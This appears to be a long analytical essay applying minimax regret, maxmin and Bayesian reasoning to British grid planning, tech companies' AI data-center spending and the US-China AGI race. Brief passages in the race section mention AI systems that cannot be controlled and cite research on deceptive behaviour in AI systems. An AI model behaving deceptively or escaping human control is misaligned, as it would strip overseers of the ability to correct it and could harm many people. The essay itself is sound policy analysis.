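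Choosing among whole projects brings complications that don't arise when buying capacity by the megawatt. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects whose costs add up. Each costs 3 if it is built but not needed, and 4 if it is needed but not built. Under minimax regret, each is worth building when judged alone. When the two are judged together, building neither risks a regret of 8, building both risks 6 and building one risks 4, so the rule selects only one. The decision can also depend on more than two scenarios. In another of their examples, with three projects and five scenarios, removing any one scenario changes the decision.

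### A £10 million change

NESO, which is taking on a broader role under the Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP), commissioned Frazer-Nash Consultancy and the University of Edinburgh to review its decision rule. In *CSNP*, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) tested least worst regret on data representing an earlier network decision. They compared the costs of all 32 combinations of five possible reinforcements, labeled A to E, in four scenarios. One of the combinations was to build nothing.

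The main report gives the correct formula for regret but wrongly describes it in words as a combination's cost minus the lowest cost of that same combination in any scenario. That would measure how much a combination's cost varies between scenarios, so one that was equally expensive in all of them would have zero regret. The accompanying university note by Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, correctly compares each combination with the cheapest one in the same scenario.

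Building all five reinforcements, A to E, was the least worst regret choice because its largest regret, £1.5 million, was the smallest of any option. The analysts then raised the cost of that combination by £10 million, or 0.04 percent, in a single scenario, Falling Short, in which Britain cuts its emissions slowly. Those figures imply an original cost of about £25 billion. The increase changed the recommendation to building only A, B, C and E.

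Palmer and colleagues compared this with a robust Bayesian analysis, which gives each scenario a probability and finds the plan with the lowest expected cost. It repeats this for every combination of probabilities and counts how often each plan is cheapest. Before the change, building all five was cheapest in 99.4 percent of the combinations. Afterward, leaving out D was cheapest in 57 percent and building all five in about 43 percent.

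The review treats the reversal as evidence that small changes in uncertain costs can alter the recommendation. They can, but the favorite under the Bayesian method changed too. Any rule that picks a winner has to switch at some point, and here it switched between two plans that were almost equally good. After the change, the highest expected regret at any odds tested was about £8 million without D and about £10 million with all five, so choosing the wrong plan would make little difference relative to a cost of £25 billion.

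The Bayesian method did make the near tie obvious and show which belief would break it. The plan that left out D tended to lose when Falling Short had a probability of 40 percent or less, but it won in 84 percent of cases when the analysts considered only probabilities of at least 40 percent. An official could then ask whether slow progress on emissions was that likely. Publishing the largest regret of all 32 combinations would also have shown how close the top two were, but not which belief about the future the choice between them depended on.

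The 57 percent is the share of probability combinations in which a plan ranks first, not the chance that the plan will turn out best. Like RAND's counts of simulated futures, it depends on which cases the analysts include. Such percentages are easy to misread because the review labels them "confidence" and suggests telling ministers and the public that they can have, for example, "90% confidence in this being the best option".

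The consultants scored four methods against criteria that NESO's staff had helped to weight. Ease of explanation had the most weight. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and least worst regret second. The consultants had already excluded RAND's Robust Decision Making because they thought it could be complex, demanding and hard to communicate.

### An illusion of objectivity

The Edinburgh researchers also argue that least worst regret is popular because people consider it objective, but that "this objectivity is illusory". Someone has to decide which scenarios to include, and a scenario is either in or out. In the capacity example, a scenario requiring 49 GW adds 0.7 GW to the purchase if planners include it and nothing if they don't, however unlikely they think it is. The researchers suspect that planners might choose the extreme scenarios because these lead to a reasonable-looking answer.

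They also warn that interested parties could game the rule by adding an option with carefully chosen costs, a weakness that Anderson and Zachary had proved in general. The note gives no example of anyone doing this in Britain. National Grid had recognized the problem in its earlier review and called for including only options that someone could deliver. That would exclude unrealistic proposals, but a firm could still propose a real project and skew its estimated costs.

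NESO was also considering a version of least worst regret that gives the scenarios different weights. Dent and colleagues reject it because the weights require the same kind of judgment as probabilities but don't behave like them. The rule still depends only on the largest weighted regret, so, as in the capacity example, changing the weights may not affect the decision until another scenario has the largest weighted regret.

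They regard Bayesian analysis as, in principle, the only scientifically rational approach, and cite Savage's 1954 theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. The theorem doesn't supply the probabilities, and people who use minimax regret reject at least one of the axioms. A stronger, practical argument is that British planners know a good deal about the weather, power station failures and demand, and least worst regret can use that knowledge only in the choice of scenarios. The expert panel, which recommended the rule in 2014, had made much the same complaint from the beginning.

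National Grid's worry that people could manipulate probabilities still applies to the proposed replacement. But if a developer claims that its favorite future is 70 percent likely, a regulator can challenge that number. Under least worst regret, the same future could decide the outcome just by being the most extreme one on the list, and the regulator would be less likely to notice.

It is unclear whether NESO has adopted the review's proposal. NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool* says that NESO has "historically used" least worst regret for network planning and lists the £90,000 research project as complete. The Energy Networks Association records the project's outcome as a recommendation for robust Bayesian analysis, not a decision to use it. NESO sent the methodology for its new network plan to the regulator, Ofgem, in January 2026. Ofgem's *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology* accepts it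 subject to two conditions. The approval summarizes how NESO will identify needs and develop and appraise options, but it doesn't name a decision rule. NESO published the *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026) in April. Least worst regret was still used for buying capacity in 2026, with the extra 0.4 GW added on top.

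## Technology companies' spending on AI

British planners put a monetary cost on both too much generating capacity and too little. Leaders of technology companies make a similar comparison, but seldom give costs, when they defend their spending on data centers, the buildings full of chips that train AI models and run them for customers.

### What the leaders said

The best-known statement comes from Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held on July 23, 2024. The Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry might have overbuilt by the following year. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, replied that for Alphabet the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He said that if Alphabet did build too much, the infrastructure would last a long time and its other businesses could use it. Alphabet was then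 spending $13 billion a quarter.

In a podcast interview on September 18, 2025, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg compared the risk of overspending on AI with the risk of preparing for it too slowly. Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was "higher on the other side". He argued that a company that planned for superintelligence in five years, when it was possible in three, would be badly placed for what he considers the most important technology in history.

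Suppose building fast wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late. Under minimax regret, Meta builds fast if building slowly could cost it more than that, as Zuckerberg believes it could. He didn't specify whether Meta being late to superintelligence would also shrink its existing business, and the maxmin choice depends on this. If the existing business would be unaffected, building slowly has the better worst case, so maxmin favors it. Maxmin favors building fast only if being late would destroy more than $200 billion of that business.

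Similar statements followed in 2026. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, told a conference in October that companies have to invest for long-term growth because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed statement on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February. He discussed the dangers of buying too little and buying too much but, unlike Pichai and Zuckerberg, focused on buying too much.

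### Amodei's numbers in a table

Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion. But data centers take a year or two to build, so the company has to order them before it knows what demand will be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if it bought $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He said it would also be ruined if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He concluded that a company should buy "hundreds of billions, not trillions".

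Fivefold growth would bring revenue to $250 billion. Amodei also described a simplified AI company that spends $100 billion on computing, half to train new models and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion. Each dollar spent on computing can therefore support $1.50 of revenue. The table combines these figures, in billions of dollars. It assumes that $250 billion and $1 trillion are the only possible levels of demand, that the half-and-half split is fixed, and that unused computing earns nothing.

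| Computing bought | Profit if demand is 250 | Profit if demand is 1,000 | Worst profit | Regret if 250 | Regret if 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 333 | −83 | 167 | −83 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 667 | −417 | 333 | −417 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000 | −750 | 0 | −750 | 833 | 333 | 833 |

Under maxmin, the company buys $167 billion of computing, just enough for the lower demand. Under minimax regret, it buys $333 billion, which minimizes the largest regret by making the two regrets equal. That fits Amodei's "hundreds of billions", though other assumptions would give a different figure. The trillion-dollar purchase is dominated, since the company at best breaks even, and only if demand reaches $1 trillion.

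The table counts an $83 billion loss only as the money lost. If any loss would bankrupt the company, and bankruptcy would cost it far more than the loss itself, the minimax regret purchase falls from $333 billion to $250 billion. Without the risk of bankruptcy, raising the optimistic forecast from $1 trillion to $2 trillion increases the minimax regret purchase from $333 billion to $556 billion, however unlikely the new forecast is, and leaves the maxmin purchase unchanged.

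On these figures, overinvesting is worse than underinvesting, the opposite of Pichai's view. The company loses a dollar for each dollar it spends on computing it doesn't use, but only 50 cents of profit for each dollar it underspends. Underinvesting is worse only if the company can recover more than half the cost of what it doesn't need, or if running short costs it more than a year's sales, for instance because customers leave for good. Pichai's argument therefore depends on his remarks about reuse and about staying at the front.

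### What a surplus data center is worth

If the company could recover half the cost of unused computing, the minimax regret purchase would rise from $333 billion to $417 billion. Some surplus computing has other uses. Amodei noted that a company with too few customers can use it to do research and train stronger models. Alphabet could use it for Search and YouTube, or rent it to other companies through its cloud business.

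Only part of the investment lasts a long time, though. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years (Alphabet, quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). A company that built three years too early would still have a good building, but its servers would have used up half their accounting life.

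In July 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) described an early plan for Meta to sell its spare capacity, either as access to AI models running on its machines or as raw computing power. Zuckerberg soon confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, points out that renting out computing is a lower-margin business that Meta has never run. Shares in specialist firms that already rent out AI chips fell on the news, presumably because investors expected more competition.

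Meta could most easily resell data center capacity when demand for AI is high, which is when it would least need to. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported in October 2026 that it had sold out its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Meta could find tenants in such a market. But if Meta had a surplus because AI demand had fallen short across the industry, its rivals would be trying to rent out their data centers too. The assumption that Meta could recover half the cost would then fail in the only state where it matters.

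The loss could also exceed a year's spending. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together these equal about two years of Alphabet's revenue at that quarter's rate, as reported in EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Alphabet would get something of value for much of that money even in a slump, but it has promised to spend far more than it has spent so far. Zuckerberg's "couple hundred billion" also looks low, since Meta plans to invest $135–145 billion in 2026 alone.

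A company without other profitable businesses can run out of money if investors stop funding it. Zuckerberg said that Meta's survival didn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depended on continuing to raise money. In a bankruptcy, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and lenders, landlords and suppliers bear the remaining losses.

### Who else bears the cost

All these comparisons use the company's own utilities, but a slump in AI spending would hurt many people who had no part in the decision. Lazarus recalls that the collapse of internet stocks in the early 2000s wiped out more than $5 trillion of market value. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings equaled 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the average from 2009 to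 2024.

People outside the companies can also gain from overbuilding. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that railroads and fiber-optic cables usually proved more valuable than even their promoters had expected, although many of the companies that built them had borrowed too much and failed. If wasted money were the only danger, a country might reasonably want more data centers than shareholders would fund.

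But building faster may also mean developing dangerous AI sooner. A company loses its own value if it goes bankrupt or if its AI causes a catastrophe, but nearly all the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people. A company calculating its own regret counts only its small share of that harm. Several company leaders have proposed slowing development, so they are evidently aware of this danger, but they leave it out when they argue for spending.

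Ordinary shareholders have a narrower objection, because many of them own stock in several of these companies through index funds. If Meta builds too slowly and its customers go to Google, these investors lose on one holding and gain on another. If both companies overbuild, they lose on both. Underbuilding therefore causes them less regret than it causes the company's management, while overbuilding causes about the same amount.

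### Does a rival's spending raise the regret of holding back?

Amodei asked his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, whether buying $1 trillion of computing a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Which of them is right depends on what the computing is for. Companies that use it to serve customers compete on price. Amodei compares the industry to a Cournot market, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. In such a market, a rival's spending is a reason to build less. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 10 to build and sells for 100 minus the total number of units. If the rival has 30 units, a firm earns most by building 30 too, and building only 20 has a regret of 100. If the rival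 has 50 units, the firm earns most by building 20, and building 30 has a regret of 100.

Spending on training, by contrast, counts as racing when customers want the best model. A company that stopped training would soon fall behind and lose business to rivals with better models. A rival's spending therefore raises the regret of holding back, and each company that responds by spending more raises that regret for the others. In December 2025 Amodei said that competition with other companies and with authoritarian countries created "a lot of pressure to push things".

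Executives tend to think other companies' plans are excessive, but not their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that he was worried about the world's data center plans but not about his own company's. Amodei had the impression that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet".

### How the bets stood in late 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald calculates, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In January their plans for the year had added up to a little over $640 billion. By October the total was $720–740 billion, and Fitzgerald thought $1 trillion likely for 2027. (These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.)

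The overcapacity that Sandler asked about in 2024 had not arrived. In February 2026 Pichai told analysts that his main worry was a lack of computing capacity, because power, land and supplies were short (Fortune, 2026). In October Porat still called Alphabet "capacity constrained". Broadcom's chief executive said in September that the chip company could have shipped significantly more chips, but that he wasn't sure customers would have them running in good time. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, attributes the company's cautious forecast partly to a shortage of sites. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

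Revenue grew quickly too. Google's cloud revenue rose 103 percent from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. In the second quarter, the cloud business made an operating profit of $8.8 billion, more than triple that of a year earlier. Meta's total revenue rose 26 percent to $64.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). However, most of Meta's business is advertising, and the company expected its AI system Muse to become profitable only after running costs fell and sales grew.

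The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow, which is the cash they generate after paying for investments, fell 70 percent in a year, from $209 billion to $62 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and Meta was selling $35 billion of new stock. Negative cash flow is normal for a fast-growing business, so it doesn't prove that the investment is bad. Companies spread the cost of a server over about six years, so most of the recent spending has not yet been deducted from profits, and those profits don't yet prove that the investment is good. Companies usually write down equipment, recording that it is worth less than their books show, after demand has weakened.

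Some investors think the companies understate the danger of spending too much. Alphabet's shares fell more than 6 percent the day after it raised its spending plans in July. In late October, AFP's *Wall Street tech rout deepens on doubts over AI spending* (2026) described investors as increasingly impatient for returns. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted that the boom would most likely end in massive destruction of capital in the United States as customers moved to cheaper Chinese models. Porat said it was illogical to claim that a company couldn't earn a return when it had more demand than it could meet.

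Porat's reply is strong evidence against a glut in 2026, but it doesn't fully answer Wood. A sold-out data center shows that customers want computing at today's price. Wood is concerned about the price once cheaper competitors arrive, because the servers have to earn back their cost over six years. In addition, some of today's customers are AI companies that pay partly with investors' money, and that funding could stop.

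### Regret or expected profit?

Maximizing expected profit can explain the same choices. If demand were equally likely to fall anywhere between $250 billion and $1 trillion, a company following that rule in Amodei's simplified model would buy $333 billion of computing, the same amount as under minimax regret. The two rules coincided in the same way for British generating capacity. Shopkeepers also weigh buying too much against buying too little when they stock extra milk because an unhappy customer costs them more than a spoiled carton, and they don't need a theory of regret to do so.

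The same goes for Zuckerberg's comparison. Suppose being late would cost Meta $800 billion, a figure he didn't give. Building fast then has the higher expected profit if superintelligence has more than a 20 percent chance of coming early. Someone who thought that chance was 30 percent would build fast just to maximize expected profit.

Most of the leaders also argue from what they think is likely, whereas minimax regret ignores probabilities. Amodei spoke of a "demand prediction problem" and said Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth but not for a full tenfold increase. Porat pointed to existing demand. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, forecast in October 2026 that AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Zuckerberg came closest to regret reasoning, because he called early superintelligence "possible" without estimating its probability and compared the sizes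 of the two mistakes. But even he spoke of which "risk" was higher, and "risk" usually covers both the likelihood and the size of a loss.

If a company leader thought high demand very unlikely but kept building for fear of missing it, that would be clear evidence of minimax regret. Pichai, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Porat all expected AI to be enormously valuable, so their companies' spending is not such evidence.

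## The American debate over racing China or slowing down, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member panel that advises Congress, made a race for AGI its top recommendation of the year. Two years later the heads of several leading American AI companies were asking for the race to slow down. Each side feared a different irreparable loss.

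### The case for racing

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its "DX" priority rating. The report also found that the United States already led in AI models and total computing power, so the commission's case rested on what would happen if China pulled ahead. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told a hearing that this would leave the United States at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024).

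Kuiken, who had proposed the program, explained why in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was less worried about light regulation than about being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

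Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give whoever has it complete military dominance over whoever doesn't. A dictator could use it to conquer other countries and to rule permanently at home, with robot police that never rebel. If America and its allies lose, Aschenbrenner writes, "we risk it all." He doesn't claim to know what the Chinese government intends, but thinks America should plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

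The Trump administration took a similar view in its AI action plan of July 2025, arguing that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official. Some Biden officials had thought much the same. In interviews by the China specialist Graham Webster, quoted in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, former officials describe accepting lost exports and worse relations with China because AI might soon give one country a major advantage.

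In all these texts, the feared state is one where a lead in AI is decisive and China gets it. They differ on which option Americans would regret. For the commissioners, it is complacency. But Aschenbrenner, in a passage that Axios (2024) quotes, predicts that leaking AGI secrets to China will be the security establishment's "single greatest regret". This is an argument for security rather than speed, because guarding the laboratories better would lengthen America's lead without anyone having to work faster.

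None of the texts gives the payoffs needed for a decision table. Rhodium Group observes in *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like or what returns it would bring. The advocates also don't apply maxmin or minimax regret, though Kuiken's advice to expect a nasty surprise comes close to worst-case planning. The following table is a reconstruction that uses illustrative utilities for the United States. In the first state of the world, China takes the decisive lead if America holds back.

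| Option | A lead is decisive | A lead isn't decisive | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Hold back | −100 | 60 | −100 | 200 |

Minimax regret and maxmin both favor racing by a wide margin, as they did for the hydrogen bomb on McMahon's numbers. The severity of losing is a reason to race here, because holding back brings no guaranteed share to compare with victory under the midpoint condition.

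Aschenbrenner defends leaving out the share by calling a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see that falling even months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break out of the treaty. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likewise saw little sign in June 2026 of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

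Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain part of the difficulty in a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Civilian and military AI are often the same system, so inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating would also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognizable. These standards would make a later settlement easier to check, but they wouldn't by themselves give anyone a share.

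### Would a lead be decisive, and how bad is second place?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 coalition troops and tens of thousands of Iraqis. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years, or perhaps only months, would be as decisive. He thinks the leading side would even be able to defeat nuclear weapons, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to disable missiles before launch.

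The political scientist James Fearon disputes that last step in the RAND and Perry World House collection. A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody can rehearse it realistically. The defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random, find other ways to deliver them, and disconnect their controls from outside networks. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups build biological or chemical weapons.

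Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that systems that excel in controlled conditions often fail against an enemy who adapts. But Drexler concedes that explosive progress could produce an asymmetry large enough for one side to dominate, so a decisive lead stays among the possible states considered under both minimax regret and maxmin.

Fearon's argument still changes the utilities for both countries. If nuclear weapons protect America from a Chinese lead, they also protect China from an American one, so coming first is worth less and coming second is less bad. If the utilities in the first column are 70 and 40 instead of 100 and −100, the largest regret from holding back falls from 200 to 30. Both rules still favor racing, but any danger that lowered the utility of racing by more than 30 would now reverse the minimax regret choice.

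A country with better models would also still have to turn them into better weapons, whereas the coalition in 1991 had already built its aircraft and trained its crews. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would soon close this gap. He may be right, but his argument then depends on a second forecast as well as the first. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Commission itself, describes a different kind of lead. China can run open AI models throughout its factories and collect data that nobody else has, so it may gain advantages even if American controls on computing power succeed. Kahl makes a similar objection to the action plan, arguing that the two countries are not racing toward a single goal.

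Leaders' beliefs about a lead can be as dangerous as the lead itself. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a government may attack because it fears a disarming strike that is a fantasy. Drexler suggests that such an attack might be a nuclear explosion high above the American coast, which would ruin unprotected data centers for hundreds of kilometers inland without directly killing anyone. The attacker might gamble that America would respond in kind. Such an attack could leave America with much less than the 100 in the table, even if it was about to win.

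### Could the winner control what it built?

When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he replied that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than the Chinese one. His answer assumes that one of the two governments would control the system. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach argues that the proposal in *Situational Awareness* for a government takeover of the leading laboratories also depends on AI remaining controllable, and that research on deceptive behavior in AI systems has weakened that assumption.

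Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the RAND and Perry World House volume that rivalry makes the problem worse, because companies and countries cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead. Sarah Kreps argues instead that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, which invites miscalculation. The volume's editors note that her case depends on competitors being willing to be open under pressure. American companies keep their strongest models private for months, which suggests they may not be. Kreps's argument also concerns war between states more than loss of control.

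Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously and sees it as a reason to be far ahead. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it, perhaps by pausing for six months during the most dangerous period, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin. But racing to build a lead can also provoke the rival into speeding up, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, and then the lead never grows long enough to allow a pause.

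In two further states, hurried development is worth −500 to the United States because it produces a system that nobody can control. In one, American restraint prevents the disaster, and holding back is worth 40. In the other, China builds the same system anyway, so holding back is also worth −500.

| Danger added to the first table | Largest regret, race | Largest regret, hold back | Minimax regret | Maxmin |
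|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | Race | Race |
| Disaster that restraint prevents | 540 | 200 | Hold back | Hold back |
| Disaster whatever America does | 10 | 200 | Race | Tie |
| Both | 540 | 200 | Hold back | Tie |

Someone who believes in uncontrollable AI can therefore still favor racing under minimax regret, provided they are sure that restraint wouldn't prevent the disaster.

### The suicide region

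The economist David Tan builds a whole model on that proviso. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two countries, either of which can deploy AGI at any moment. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system does what its maker intends, D the cost of ruin to each country, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are

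first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares being first with being second. The country prefers to deploy first whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster might be.

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, the system is as likely to fail as to work, each country loses 2,000 if it fails, deploying subtracts 100 from a country's payoff, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −600, while waiting for the rival to deploy has an expected payoff of −1,000, so each country rushes to deploy even though it expects a heavy loss. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so if the prize exceeds 200, but its expected payoff is positive only if the prize exceeds 2,200. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region".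 If each country lost 4,000 from a failure, the upper figure would rise to 4,200 and the lower one would stay at 200, so a worse disaster widens the region.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting protects nobody if the rival's system can ruin everyone.

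The cancellation is algebraically correct, but in both lines somebody deploys now. Tan defends this by arguing that the race has begun and that the rival's acceleration is the default. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in an earlier model that Tan discusses, consider the choice before a race starts and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. We can make the rival's choice uncertain by adding a state in which it would wait. If both wait, there is no prize yet and no disaster, which the table counts as 0.

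| Option | Rival about to deploy | Rival waits | Worst utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −600 | −600 | −600 | 600 |
| Wait | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 400 |

Maxmin favors deploying, while minimax regret favors waiting. As Tan says, the regret of waiting, πV − I, doesn't depend on D. But the regret of deploying when the rival would have waited is (1 − π)D − (πV − I), which grows with D. Minimax regret therefore favors waiting whenever the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is more than twice the expected gain from being first. If D were 4,000, the regret of deploying would be 1,600 and the regret of waiting would still be 400. A larger catastrophe deters someone who follows minimax regret, as long as the rival might wait.

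These figures still average over π, which assumes that the odds of keeping control are known. If they are unknown, success and failure have to be treated as separate states. Deploying is then worth 900 in success and −2,100 in failure, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth 0 in success and −2,000 in failure.

| What the chooser knows | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Rival will deploy, odds of control known | Deploy | Deploy |
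| Rival will deploy, odds unknown | Wait | Deploy |
| Rival may wait, odds known | Deploy | Wait |
| Rival may wait, odds unknown | Wait | Wait |

Maxmin favors waiting in the second row only because deploying lowers the payoff by 100 when ruin comes either way. Minimax regret favors deploying because waiting would forgo 900 if the rival's system worked. Under minimax regret, Tan's conclusion holds only if the rival is certain to deploy.

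A country has more reason to race if it believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of working and its rival's only 40 percent, its payoff from coming second is −1,200 instead of −1,000, and its reason to go first grows with the size of the disaster. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has justified taking part in the race by pointing to the shortcomings of others, though they can't all be the safest.

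Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they do not change the payoffs. He would require whoever deploys first to post a large sum and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate, though he admits that the ideal sum, twice the cost of global ruin, is more than anyone has. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 48 percent to align private decisions with the common interest, close to the even split that the midpoint condition required.

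He also finds that reliable monitoring calms a race while both countries are far from the finish, but that near the end, the country that is behind may deploy an unsafe system at once if it can see its rival is about to win. This complicates Drexler's description of early joint work on verification and safety standards as "zero-regret options". Joint work on verification is probably close to zero-regret now, but it might not be if the monitoring were still running in the last months of a race with nothing else agreed.

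### Planning for eight futures

In January 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) organize the essay around three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing. They consider two answers to each question, which gives eight possible worlds, and work out a policy for each.

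The 2024 recommendation to Congress suits one of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, the one where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. For that world they consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0" but also an agreement with China to limit development until safety systems catch up, which they think would be fragile. If China isn't racing, America can pace its own development and doesn't need a crash program. If copying is easy, a national champion brings little security, because rivals will soon have whatever it builds. In the four worlds without superintelligence, getting AI into wide use matters more than being first to invent it.

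That count isn't a probability, and the first world could be the most likely or the most dangerous. Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. They look for policies that work in several worlds, can be reversed, and do little damage if the main forecast is wrong. Support for computing power, energy, skilled people, basic research, safety work and alliances passes this test in most of the worlds. The method resembles RAND's Robust Decision Making more than Savage's rule, since it starts from a judgment of likelihood and doesn't compute the largest shortfall. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) ask officials to prepare for disruptive events whatever those officials expect from AI. Despite the paper's title, this isn't the same as following maxmin.

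The essay has no separate axis for whether superintelligence would be safe. It discusses loss of control within the individual worlds and suggests adding "beneficial" and "dangerous" superintelligence to the framework if superintelligence comes within reach. That may be too late to inform the choice between racing and slowing down, because in the reconstruction above, a disaster that restraint could prevent reversed the choice.

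### The slowdown proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown itself. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, summarizes Amodei's idea as putting independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories and coordinating safety standards across companies and governments.

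Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. To slow the feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up development of the next, the law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

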